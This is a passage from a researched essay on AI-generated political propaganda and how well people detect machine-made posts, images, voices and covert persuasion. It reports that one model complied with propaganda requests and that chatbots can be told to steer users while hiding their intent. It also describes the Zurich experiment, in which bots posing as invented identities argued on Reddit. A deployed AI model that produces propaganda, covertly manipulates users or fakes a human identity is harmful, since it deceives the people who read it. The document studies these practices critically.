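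Their study also found that developers had guarded unevenly against such requests. OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 refused the prompt, as did Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI's GPT-4o complied. All of these models are now old. A standing instruction to GPT-4o not to produce propaganda made almost no difference, and the classifier still labelled 99% of its articles as propaganda.

Further training worked much better. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 on pairs of articles about the same claim, one neutral and one propagandistic, to prefer the neutral one. With the most effective method, the share of its articles that the classifier labelled as propaganda fell from 77% to 10%, and the average number of techniques per article fell from 24.1 to 1.8. However, people can download Llama 3.1 and run it on their own machines, so a propagandist could keep using the original version.

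### Obvious and hidden uses

Technologists described getting around safeguards this way in interviews for a working paper also called *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the countries' 2024 elections. In Taiwan they spoke to people who try to counter propaganda, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India they also spoke to people who make political content, including consultants and influencers.

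The fact-checkers and their colleagues had expected a wave of deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of things that politicians never said or did, but they saw relatively few. Daepp and colleagues classify what people made instead by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal promotes or attacks a candidate. They use the word "deepfake" only for attacks in which the use of AI is hidden.

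| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotes a candidate** | "Soft fake": a cloned voice makes a candidate sing | "Auth fake": a candidate approves a speech that AI has dubbed into another language |
| **Attacks a candidate** | "Deep roast": a face-swap puts two opposition leaders into a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfake": an altered speech has a politician say something controversial |

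The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people, and often didn't need to deceive them. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had deliberately made one image of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI-generated. He thought people who understood the story behind the image didn't care whether it was real.

Newspaper cartoons work the same way. A cartoonist who draws a finance minister as a pickpocket is suggesting that the minister's taxes are theft, not that he steals wallets. Readers can accept or reject that comparison while knowing how the picture was made, and no one can refute it by pointing out that an artist drew it. Similarly, recognising an image as AI-made settles only the origin judgement. The viewer still has to decide whether the suggestion is fair and who gains from it.

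Creators also had selfish reasons to be open about AI. A realistic fake could lead to a defamation case in India, and one influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, began visibly watermarking his work after a deepfake of a Bollywood actress caused a national scandal. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a marketing firm, said that nobody in his small industry would hire him again if they caught him doing something shady.

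Such pressures work only on people who can be identified. When the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs began charging $1 a month, Indian fact-checkers saw its use for voice clones drop, apparently because paying customers were no longer anonymous. Foreign operators and anonymous troll groups have much less to fear.

In Taiwan, the bigger worry was distortion, Daepp and colleagues' term for making some stories seem to be everywhere while crowding out others. For example, after a government alert mistranslated a satellite flight as a missile launch, floods of AI-reworded posts appeared. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared the tactic to a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers overwhelm a website with requests. Any one post may be accurate or an opinion that no one can check, so fact-checking posts one by one misses the effect of their volume.

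AI is useful for distortion because it supplies variety. An Indian influencer said that people pushing a hashtag used ChatGPT to vary their captions so that fact-checkers would not spot a paid campaign. People still did the posting because their labour was cheap. Daepp and colleagues report that, in the experiment in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, reworded messages were more likely than copied ones to look like a real consensus. Readers who believe in that consensus mistake one author for many independent ones.

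Fact-checkers in Taiwan used to recognise mainland Chinese operations by their mistakes in converting simplified characters to the traditional ones that Taiwanese people use, but AI can avoid such mistakes. Fluency can also raise suspicion, though. Ethan Tu, who founded a popular Taiwanese forum, noticed accounts that argued there in Chinese and in the United States in English at the same time. He suspected them because real Taiwanese users could not have switched between the languages so quickly and so well.

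These interviews are good evidence of how political consultants and fact-checkers see their work, but weaker evidence of how common deception is. People who sell political content have an incentive to describe it as harmless, and fact-checkers may never see a successful deepfake. Daepp and colleagues did not interview makers of political content in Taiwan. They also did not study audiences, so Shrivastav's view that obviously AI-generated content persuades just as well is a professional's opinion.

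### Advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

Obviously AI-generated content has since become a large part of American campaigning. By May 2026, a research group that tracks political advertising had found 33 AI-assisted ads, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports 220 ads and $137 million by 11 October, compared with less than $50,000 in the 2024 campaigns. Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the money. A week after the election, Deck (2026) put the final total at $187 million in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

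These figures are a poor measure of how much money went into misleading voters. They cover what sponsors spent on showing the ads, which is usually far more than the AI work would cost. They also include ads that AI made only part of, such as a shot of a handshake that would once have come from a stock library.

In September, 69% of the ads had no disclaimer about their use of AI, and those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. By October, the share of ads without a disclaimer had passed 70%. More than 30 states had some law on AI-generated media in political ads by June, according to the law-firm guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, but no federal rule required a disclaimer. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork of state laws for many of the missing disclaimers.

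The real share without a disclaimer is probably even higher. The Wesleyan Media Project finds ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own staff's observations. Ads without a disclaimer are harder to find because someone has to notice the AI.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, appeared in several of these ads against his will. In one, he wears a dress and sings about transgender children in a parody of a song from *The Sound of Music*. Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that a conservative nonprofit published the ad and that it drew millions of views. In other clips, a fake Talarico reads aloud posts that the fact-checking site PolitiFact confirmed the real Talarico had written on X. His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue on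 God and gender.

Noticing the AI would help a viewer differently in each case. The song is so plainly a parody that hardly anyone needs the warning. With the posts, a viewer who spots the fake voice might wrongly conclude that the words are fake too. The monologue is the most troublesome because a viewer may see at once that the crayon is a joke and still assume that the speech fairly summarizes what Talarico believes. Only comparing it with his real statements would correct that.

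Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan Media Project's directors, told Rogelberg that voters who recognise that an ad was made with AI may still be influenced by the misinformation in it. He also worried about voters who respond by believing nothing. These are an experienced observer's expectations, and they can't be tested with the ad counts.

Talarico won his election, but his win is weak evidence either way of whether AI-generated ads work, because a candidate can win despite ads that cost him votes, and nobody knows what his margin would have been without them. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports Republican strategists' view that campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

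Rafferty (2026), in *Scripps News poll*, describes an October poll in which 43% of voters said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. People can report being fooled only if they later found out, or think they did, so the poll can't measure how many never noticed.

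## Can people tell that a machine made a political message?

Because researchers know where each message in an experiment came from, they can count the people who fail to notice a fake, which a poll can't do. In November 2026, Sejin Paik and other researchers at Georgetown University published such a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected almost 700 posts that social media users had written about the 2024 US presidential debate, and 1,690 AI-generated imitations of such posts. Crónica Viva's *Usuarios apenas distinguen textos políticos hechos por IA* (2026) reports that, in two experiments, the team showed pairs of posts, one real and one generated, to a total of 1,122 people and asked them which post AI had probably written.

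Participants picked the right post 58.6% of the time. They did better with TikTok posts and worse with X posts. They were also more likely to think a human had written a post if its tone was negative. Handley (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial ya engaña a los usuarios con publicaciones políticas*, takes this as a sign that people rely on associations about language that don't always hold.

Guessing alone would score 50% on average. Someone who recognised the AI post in about 17% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also score 58.6%. The usual formula for discrimination in a choice between two items, d′ = √2 × z(share correct), gives about 0.31. The careful judge in the earlier scoring example had a d′ of 1.68.

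Showing the posts in pairs also made the task easier than it is in ordinary life. Participants could compare two posts on the same subject, and they knew that exactly one was AI-generated. A person with the same sensitivity (d′) who saw posts one at a time, half of them AI-generated, would be right about 56% of the time.

The share of AI-generated posts on a real feed need not be half. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports that GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, flagged over 18% of the social media posts that its AI Vision tool had scanned since mid-July. If 18% of a reader's feed were AI-generated, and she had a d′ of 0.31 and no bias toward answering "AI" or "human", only 22% of the posts she called AI would be AI, four percentage points more than in the feed as a whole. The 18% is a vendor's count of posts on all subjects, so the share among political posts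 could be quite different.

### Were the human posts human?

Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, questions how the experiment classified some posts as human-written. In a comment for SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), he objects that the Georgetown team knew which texts AI had written but only assumed that people had written the posts it took from social media. The team used Botometer, a program that estimates whether an account is automated, and Gayo Avello cites three papers that question its reliability. Even if Botometer were perfectly accurate, a real person with a real account may have asked a chatbot to write the post.

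He is right about the assumption, but we can estimate how much error it could introduce. If AI wrote a supposedly human post, both posts in the pair are AI-written and there is no correct answer. Participants will then agree with the researchers' key about half the time, which pulls the measured accuracy toward 50%. The table shows what accuracy on the properly labelled pairs would have produced the observed 58.6%.

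| Share of "human" posts that AI actually wrote | Accuracy on the properly labelled pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 58.6% |
| 1.4% | 58.7% |
| 18% | 60.5% |
| 42% | 64.8% |

The first nonzero share comes from *Synthetic Politics* (2025), which ran detection software on X posts about the 2024 election and classed about 1.4% of the texts as AI-generated. The other two are Cui's 2026 figures for all platforms and for LinkedIn. The 1.4% is the best guide to posts about a 2024 debate, although it doesn't cover TikTok and detectors miss some AI text. Even at the LinkedIn rate, which is surely too high for this purpose, people would be wrong in more than a third of the pairs. The calculation could underestimate the problem if the unrecognised AI posts looked more artificial than the team's own imitations, since participants would then have had good reason to choose the "wrong" post.

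Gayo Avello also questions what the result is good for. The team argues for automatic filters because human judgement is inadequate. He replies that people filter spam because it is annoying, even though they can recognise it perfectly well, so the case for filters doesn't depend on people being bad at detection. He also calls it rather naive to test automatic detection by asking a language model whether a text is human, as the team did. And he doesn't understand why synthetic texts should threaten democracy when human texts supposedly don't. That last point is strong, given how much propaganda people have written themselves. But he is too dismissive when he calls the main finding unsurprising. Knowing that the figure is close to 59%, and not 50% or 80%, is useful because it affects how much to trust a reader who says "that's a bot".

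### Asking about origin and truth separately

The Georgetown participants judged only origin. In an older experiment, *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge both the origin and the truth of the same tweets, so the results can show whether people who are good at one judgement are also good at the other. Twitter users and GPT-3 had each written both true and false tweets, on subjects including climate change and the supposed link between vaccines and autism. The 697 participants came from the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, the United States and Ireland.

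Readers were good at recognising false tweets, but they did no better than guessing when judging whether a person or GPT-3 had written a tweet. According to the summary in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, they scored 0.92 out of 1 at recognising false tweets by people and 0.89 at recognising false tweets by GPT-3. They scored about 0.5 at identifying who wrote a tweet, whether or not it was true.

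Asking only "real or fake?" would have mixed these results. A participant who called an accurate GPT-3 tweet "real" would have been right about its content but wrong about its author, and the researchers would have had to choose which judgement to score. People may not judge the truth of a new rumour as well, because the vaccine claim had circulated for many years and many participants had probably heard that it was false.

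Spitale and colleagues also found that people tended to call both kinds of tweet human. An average of 0.5 can hide this tendency. Someone who calls 60% of all tweets human, regardless of who wrote them, will be right about 60% of the human ones and 40% of the machine ones, which averages 50%.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, used sliders instead of yes-or-no questions. Participants read news fragments and rated each one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and separately from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". The machine-written fragments came from six models, ranging from GPT-4o to models with about seven billion parameters, which can run on an ordinary computer. The paper reports 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people. Their ratings of human and machine text differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and the average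 rating for each model was close to the middle of the scale.

This study's design can't support a strong conclusion, although its result looks like even stronger evidence of failure than the Georgetown result. About 98% of the fragments were machine-made. If participants saw the two kinds in that proportion, only about 46 of the judgements concerned human writing. The average ratings for the six models show which way readers leaned, but testing whether readers could tell machine text from human text requires comparing their ratings of both. With so few judgements of human writing, the uncertainty is roughly 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, so the data would not rule out the modest ability that Paik's team measured.

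The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The reported difference of 0.04 fits the test statistic only if the two groups were about equal in size. With a 98-to-2 split, the same statistic implies a difference of about 0.13. The stated minimum of five fragments per participant would also mean at least 5,270 judgements from 1,054 people, not 2,318. The experiment is a good way to study the question, but its results should not be treated as precise.

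Loth and colleagues found two patterns worth following up. Accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments, then fell after about 30, as people answered "fake" more often. However, three-quarters of the participants rated 22 fragments or fewer, so the decline comes from a minority who rated unusually many. The second pattern was that one group of participants distrusted nearly everything and another trusted nearly everything, whoever had written it.

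All six of those models are now old. Newer ones may be harder to recognise, since *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* found that text from more recent models was generally more likely to pass as human than text from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Readers have changed too, because many now see chatbot prose every day at work. Nobody has repeated one experiment with the same texts over several years, so it is hard to say whether the models or the readers are improving faster.

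The same work tested several formats, including news articles and social media replies. News articles were the format most likely to pass as human in two of its experiments and the least likely in another. A difference between formats can evidently reverse when the topic or the instructions change, so the difference between TikTok and X may not hold in other settings.

Machine text can even seem more genuine than what people really said. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had language models answer questions from the BBC's political programme *Question Time* as if they were the panellists. A cross-section of the British public, 948 people according to 404 Media, judged the imitations more authentic and more relevant than the panellists' real answers. The panellists were at a disadvantage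 because they answered aloud in a studio, and spoken sentences often look clumsy in print. A propagandist who invents a quotation has the same advantage over the person quoted.

### Bots in a live discussion

Social media users usually see a message in the middle of an exchange and can look at what else the account has written, but this context doesn't seem to help them much in spotting bots. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024) asked over 1,000 people to pick out the bots in discussion threads. The participants did poorly, though they could still feel some discomfort when reading machine-written posts. In *LLMs Among Us* (2024), participants knew they were in discussions with both people and bots, but identified the other users correctly only 42% of the time. Whether that is worse than guessing depends on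 how many of the users were bots. The persona that the researchers gave a bot affected the answers more than the choice of model did.

Those participants were at least looking for bots. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested what happens when nobody is. Their setting was r/ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster publicly awards its author a symbol called a delta. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers entered these debates with accounts whose comments language models wrote. The team described its method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*

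The process had several steps. A program selected a new post, and a model wrote a number of possible replies. A second model compared them and chose the one it rated most persuasive. A researcher then checked the reply, and one of the accounts posted it after a delay, as a person would have needed time to type. The team tried three versions:

- **Generic:** the model saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** another model first read the poster's earlier activity on Reddit and estimated their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
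- **Community-aligned:** the team trained the model on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The draft analyses 478 posts. The personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-aligned ones 9%, compared with about 3% for ordinary users. Much of the gap may come from effort, since an ordinary comment may be a quick remark, while each AI reply was the best of several attempts. The 3% therefore doesn't show how a determined human debater would have done.

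Many of the comments also claimed a false identity, such as that of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. These identity claims were manufactured, regardless of how good the accompanying arguments were. According to the draft, no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments.

### What silence can show

The researchers observed only what people wrote in public, so they could have missed readers who suspected a machine but didn't say so. A suspicious reader has little reason to write anything. The forum's rules forbid members to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith and ask them to contact the moderators instead. A reader could also vote the comment down or scroll past. Some posters may have suspected a machine and awarded the delta anyway because the argument was good.

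Many readers could have been suspicious without anyone making a public accusation. In a hypothetical case where 20 people read each of 478 comments and one reading in ten raised a suspicion, there would be 956 suspicions. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a public accusation, there would still be a 38% chance (0.999⁹⁵⁶) of no accusation at all. If most readers had spotted the bots at once, somebody would very probably have said so, regardless of the forum's rules. But we can't tell from the lack of accusations whether 1% of readers had doubts or 10% did.

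When the experiment became public, Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, wrote that the company had detected many of the bot accounts. Software may have flagged how the accounts behaved rather than what they wrote. Still, the bots' success with users doesn't show how long they would have lasted on the platform.

To measure detection, the team would have had to show a sample of the forum's members both bot and human comments and ask them which were which. Asking would have made participants suspicious and turned the field experiment into another laboratory test, which is why suspicion is hardest to measure in the most natural settings.

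The experiment caused an outcry, mainly because the forum's members had not agreed to take part. The forum also bans undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that they had reviewed every comment for harm. That defence is weak for the invented identities, because people sympathised with traumas that no one had suffered. The team decided not to publish the results formally, so outsiders have only a short draft and little way to check it.

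### Texts with two authors

Even the Zurich comments were partly human work, because people designed the prompts and decided whether each reply should appear. This division of labour is common, and it undermines the question "human or AI?" more seriously than the models' fluency does. Fluency makes the answer hard to find, but the question may have no single answer when a person and a model both produced the text.

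To produce a political post, someone has to choose the subject, supply the facts, write the text and decide to publish it. The nurse in the earlier example, who asks a chatbot to shorten her three angry paragraphs, does everything except part of the wording. A consultancy that asks a model for forty complaints about electricity bills chooses the subject and decides to publish, but leaves the facts and the wording to the model. A politician may dictate notes in the car, have a model turn them into a column and then rewrite half of it. Calling all three texts "AI-generated" tells readers very little about who is speaking.

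If a reader sees 100 posts and says which ones look like AI, the reader's measured accuracy also depends on how the researcher classifies posts that mix human and AI writing.

| Kind of post | Number | Called AI by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Written without AI | 60 | 12 |
| Written by a person, then polished by AI | 25 | 10 |
| Generated entirely by AI | 15 | 12 |

If the researcher counts the polished posts as human, the reader has an 80% hit rate and a 26% false-alarm rate, a difference of 54 points. If the researcher counts them as AI, the hit rate drops to 55% and the false-alarm rate to 20%, a difference of 35 points. The reader's answers are identical in both cases. An experiment avoids this problem by using only posts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, but it then leaves out the mixed posts that people actually read. The same problem underlies Gayo Avello's objection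 that the Georgetown team's human posts could contain AI text even when a person ran the account.

A sliding scale could record that a person and a machine wrote a message together, but the ones in use don't. On the scale that Loth and colleagues used, a rating of 50 means that the reader is unsure, not that a person and a machine each wrote half. Researchers could instead ask about each contribution, such as whether the named person supplied the facts or approved the final wording. Readers would probably be no better at guessing the answers from style, but the questions would be about something that matters to them. A reader who wants to know whether a nurse really saw her bill go up doesn't much care who punctuated the message.

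### Images, voices and video

Failing to recognise a machine-made recording can mislead people about what is true more directly than failing to recognise machine-written text. The claim that a minister took a bribe may be true whether a person or a machine wrote it. But a video of the minister taking the bribe is evidence only if a camera recorded the event, and a generated video does not support the claim even if the minister is guilty.

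People don't seem to be reliably better than chance at spotting deepfakes. The broadest comparison, a meta-analysis titled *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024), pooled results from 56 papers and found an average accuracy of 55.5%. Accuracy averaged 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. None of these four averages differed reliably from 50%, and their margins of error were too wide to rank the media. The margin for audio ran from 38% to 83%. Many of the fakes also came from systems now several generations old.

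People did better in a test with political images. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, participants correctly identified 81.8% of AI-generated images and 64.1% of authentic ones. Counting authentic images judged to be AI as false alarms gives a false-alarm rate of 35.9%, a d′ of about 1.27, and a clear bias toward answering "AI". Participants often rejected authentic images that conflicted with their political views.

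This is roughly four times the d′ for the Georgetown posts. One likely reason is that a political image contains more to check than a short post does. A viewer can notice a misshapen hand, but can also reason that two bitter rivals would hardly have gone fishing together. In the second case, the viewer is judging whether the event happened. That gives the right answer about the image's origin when the scene is absurd but fails when it is plausible, so the score depends heavily on which images the researchers chose.

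*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people rated AI-generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones. This makes such faces useful as profile pictures for fake accounts. The paper also cites evidence that people's confidence in their judgments of faces bears little relation to whether they are right.

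In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether listeners could tell a cloned voice from the real speaker's and whether they could identify a voice as AI-generated. Listeners thought that a clone and a recording of the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, but they correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. People can therefore mistake a cloned voice for the real speaker's more easily than they can recognise it as artificial. The listeners had been told what to listen for, unlike someone who answers a call from a supposed candidate.

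AI-generated video used to be the easiest kind of fake to spot, because faces flickered and lips didn't match the words. In *Seeing is no longer Believing*, a student project at Maastricht University, Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues (2026) tested people on clips from 2025 models by Google and OpenAI. Each participant saw 20 videos without sound, so they couldn't use clues such as badly matched lips. Overall accuracy was 52.4%, ranging from 48.2% for human faces to 61.9% for crowds. A student poster is weak evidence, and none of the four categories of video was political. Still, the low score for faces is worrying, because political fakes usually need a recognisable person much more than they need a crowd.

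| Material | Result | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts, shown in pairs (Georgetown team) | 58.6% correct | 0.31 |
| Political images (*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*) | 81.8% of AI images and 64.1% of authentic ones correct | 1.27 |
| Silent video clips (Sprenger and colleagues) | 52.4% correct | 0.12, if half the clips were AI-generated and viewers had no leaning |

The three tests used different people and different materials, so the table can't prove that AI is generally easier to spot in images than in text or video. But it does show that the claim that people "can't spot AI" is too simple, since they have a fair chance of spotting it in some sets of political images and hardly any chance in some sets of posts.

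Nearly all these experiments test people alone on a fixed set of items. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* looks at r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where users post suspicious pictures and videos and work out together whether they are genuine. Such a group may do better than its members would separately, because one person who knows the street in a photograph can tell the others that the church is on the wrong side. But someone has to be suspicious enough to post the picture, and most places where people see political messages have no such discussion.

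## Can people recognise a hidden purpose when the facts are true?

Readers can't learn what a message is for by detecting that a machine wrote it or by checking its facts. The best-known account of how people judge purpose comes from marketing. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) pointed out that earlier theories had left out what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and how they use that knowledge to cope with persuasion.

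### How suspicion is supposed to work

Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* summarises the model's three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is what people believe about the subject. Agent knowledge is what they believe about the persuader, including the persuader's competence and goals. Persuasion knowledge is what they believe about persuasion tactics: which ones exist, how they work on the mind and whether they are fair.

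When the nurse blames data centres for her $22 rise in electricity costs, a reader's topic knowledge covers power prices. The reader's agent knowledge covers the nurse, and perhaps the companies that would like the council to vote no. The reader's persuasion knowledge includes the fact that campaigns sometimes invent ordinary people because readers trust such people.

None of this helps until something brings it to mind. *Persuasion and attitude change* summarises work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), who found that people's inferences about a persuader's motives depend on how easily such motives come to mind and how much mental capacity people have to spare. Someone scrolling while she cooks dinner has little to spare, but she might still stop if a second account, supposedly a plumber's, also mentioned two kids and $22.

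Once people see something as a tactic, they respond to it differently, which Friestad and Wright call a change of meaning. The two kids had seemed like a detail of the nurse's life, but now they look like a bid for sympathy. Friestad and Wright don't assume that the reader will then resist. She may look up the prices, ask the nurse a question, ignore the post, or decide that the argument is good and agree with it anyway. She will also remember the trick, which is why tactics tend to become less effective over time.

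The model fits a car showroom better than a town's online group. A car buyer already has the most important piece of agent knowledge, which is that the salesperson wants to sell a car. With a manufactured claim, the apparent agent is false. According to Xing's notes, people rely more on persuasion knowledge when they know little about the topic. A reader who knows neither the speaker nor the electricity market therefore depends almost entirely on spotting the tactic.

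Clumsy tactics are easy to spot. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Readers could see that these claims were out of place, but they have much less to notice when a fact is accurate and relevant.

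### Two accurate summaries of one programme

Suppose a town delivers meals to older residents. Last year the programme cost $1 million and served 2,000 people. This year it cost $1.2 million and served 3,000. The total cost rose by 20%, but the number of people served rose by 50%, so the cost per person fell by 20%, from $500 to $400.

A councillor who wants to close a meals programme could write, "The meals programme cost taxpayers $1.2 million this year, up 20% from last year." One who wants to expand it could write, "The cost of the meals programme fell by 20% per person this year, to $400." Both sentences are true, and a fact-checker would pass both. This is strategic framing, which means choosing which true facts to present, and how, to move an audience in a particular direction.

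Someone who reads only the first sentence can't tell which of these situations she is in:

| People served this year | Cost per person | Change from last year's $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $400 | Down 20% |
| 2,000 | $600 | Up 20% |
| 1,600 | $750 | Up 50% |

The councillor's sentence is accurate in all three cases. In the first it leaves out the best argument for the programme, and in the third it leaves out the best argument against it. A careful reader could usefully ask how many people the programme served, but the missing number wouldn't prove a hidden motive, because a clerk summarising the town's budget might write the same sentence. If schemers and clerks write the same words, a judge who sees only the words, however clever, will suspect both equally often. Her hit rate will then equal her false-alarm rate, so her d′ will be zero.

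Someone who reads both sentences is much better informed, since each supplies what the other leaves out. But she still doesn't have all the relevant facts. For example, the programme may have saved money by delivering smaller meals.

Training people to mark propaganda techniques wouldn't expose the selection either. Jose and colleagues compared the use of loaded language, exaggeration, flag-waving, appeals to fear and name-calling in human and machine propaganda, and neither sentence contains any of these. Two trained annotators could agree completely that both sentences are free of these techniques. If the councillor had written that costs "soared", the annotators might disagree about whether that was an exaggeration. More training in rhetoric wouldn't necessarily settle it, because the answer depends on inflation and the number of people served, which aren't in the text.

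Annotators do better when the aim is obvious. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) made language models write replies that promoted a product, invented a consensus or pursued some other undeclared aim. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed strongly about which replies did so. But the researchers had made the aims overt to create an easy case, and automatic detectors still became unreliable when such replies were rare.

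Framing can also change what people want. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analysed conversations about defence spending between 336 Americans and chatbots. They designed three chatbots to give the same accurate budget facts, but one framed them in favour of cuts, one in favour of increases, and one neutrally. Participants rated their preferred level of spending on an eight-point scale before and after exchanging at least six messages with a chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, those who talked to the pro-cut chatbot ended up wanting less spending, and those who talked to the pro-increase chatbot wanted more.

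But a third of conservatives resisted the pro-cut chatbot and more than half of liberals resisted the pro-increase one, hardening their original positions. A liberal can reject a case for a bigger army because she disagrees with it, without noticing that anyone has chosen the facts for her, so this resistance doesn't show that people detected a hidden purpose. She may still be defenceless against a frame she likes. The study is also exploratory and covers only one issue, and 178 of the 514 people recruited dropped out or didn't complete enough of the task to count.

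### Paid articles and promoted books

Researchers can measure how often people recognise a message's purpose only if they know that purpose themselves. Advertising provides many such messages, including native advertising, which is paid content made to look like the articles around it. The facts in a native advertisement may all be true.

*The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) reports an experiment from early 2017. A representative sample of 800 American adults saw a 515-word article about mobile banking, sponsored by Bank of America. Most saw it with a label marking it as sponsored, though some labels were vague. About 60 saw it under a reporter's byline instead, with an ordinary display advertisement in the middle. The researchers later asked everyone whether there had been any advertising on the page,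 and anyone who said yes had to explain where it was and why they thought so. An answer counted as recognition if it described the article, or the whole page, as advertising.

Only 9% of those who saw the paid version recognised it as paid. The share was 3.4% when the label read "partner content", 9.8% for wording such as "sponsored content" and 12.0% for "paid advertisement from" the bank.

In the group who saw the byline, two people (about 3%) thought the whole article was advertising. This gives a rough false-alarm rate, though the researchers didn't use it that way and two people are far too few for a precise figure. The comparison still suggests that readers who saw "partner content" were hardly more suspicious than readers of what looked like an ordinary news article.

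The 9% may be somewhat too low. Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that some participants could have taken "advertising" to mean only banners and boxes. Mobile banking is also a dull subject, and people may pay more attention to who is behind an article about abortion or war.

Participants who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 4.46 among those who didn't. This is consistent with a change of meaning, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to recognise an advertisement. Younger and better-educated participants were more likely to recognise it, and they may have differed in other ways too, such as how much they already trusted publishers.

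Even when readers look at a label, many evidently don't realise that the article is advertising. The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two earlier experiments by Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, 17 of 242 readers, or 7%, identified a paid article as advertising. The second tracked readers' eyes. When the label was in the middle of the page, 90% of readers looked at it, but only 17% of all readers in the experiment identified the articles as advertising.

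A chatbot can promote something without any separate block of paid content. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher. Others talked to a chatbot, which in some conditions was told to steer them toward those books.

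| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no steering scored zero.

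Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but 80.1% of the books those people named were sponsored. Under the persuasion knowledge model, the explanation would be that little triggered people's suspicion. They could work out what the chatbot was promoting once they thought to ask, but they seldom did. Choosing a free book is a low-stakes decision, though, and people may be more alert when a chatbot recommends a political candidate.

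The chatbot that hid its intent was about half as likely to be found out, by this measure, but it also lost about half of its advantage over the search page. It still did much better than the search page, so a sponsor who cared about secrecy might accept the smaller advantage.

### Comments from people who don't exist

An advertiser usually wants people to like a product. Someone who posts comments under invented names may instead want readers to believe that many other people hold a view. The comments can achieve this without saying anything false about the issue.

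Zerback and Töpfl (2021), in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, placed forged user comments under online news items and measured what readers then thought public opinion was. The comments were about the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, the use of toxic gas in Syria and the manipulation of the 2016 US election. A few comments were enough to shift readers' impressions of public opinion in the intended direction.

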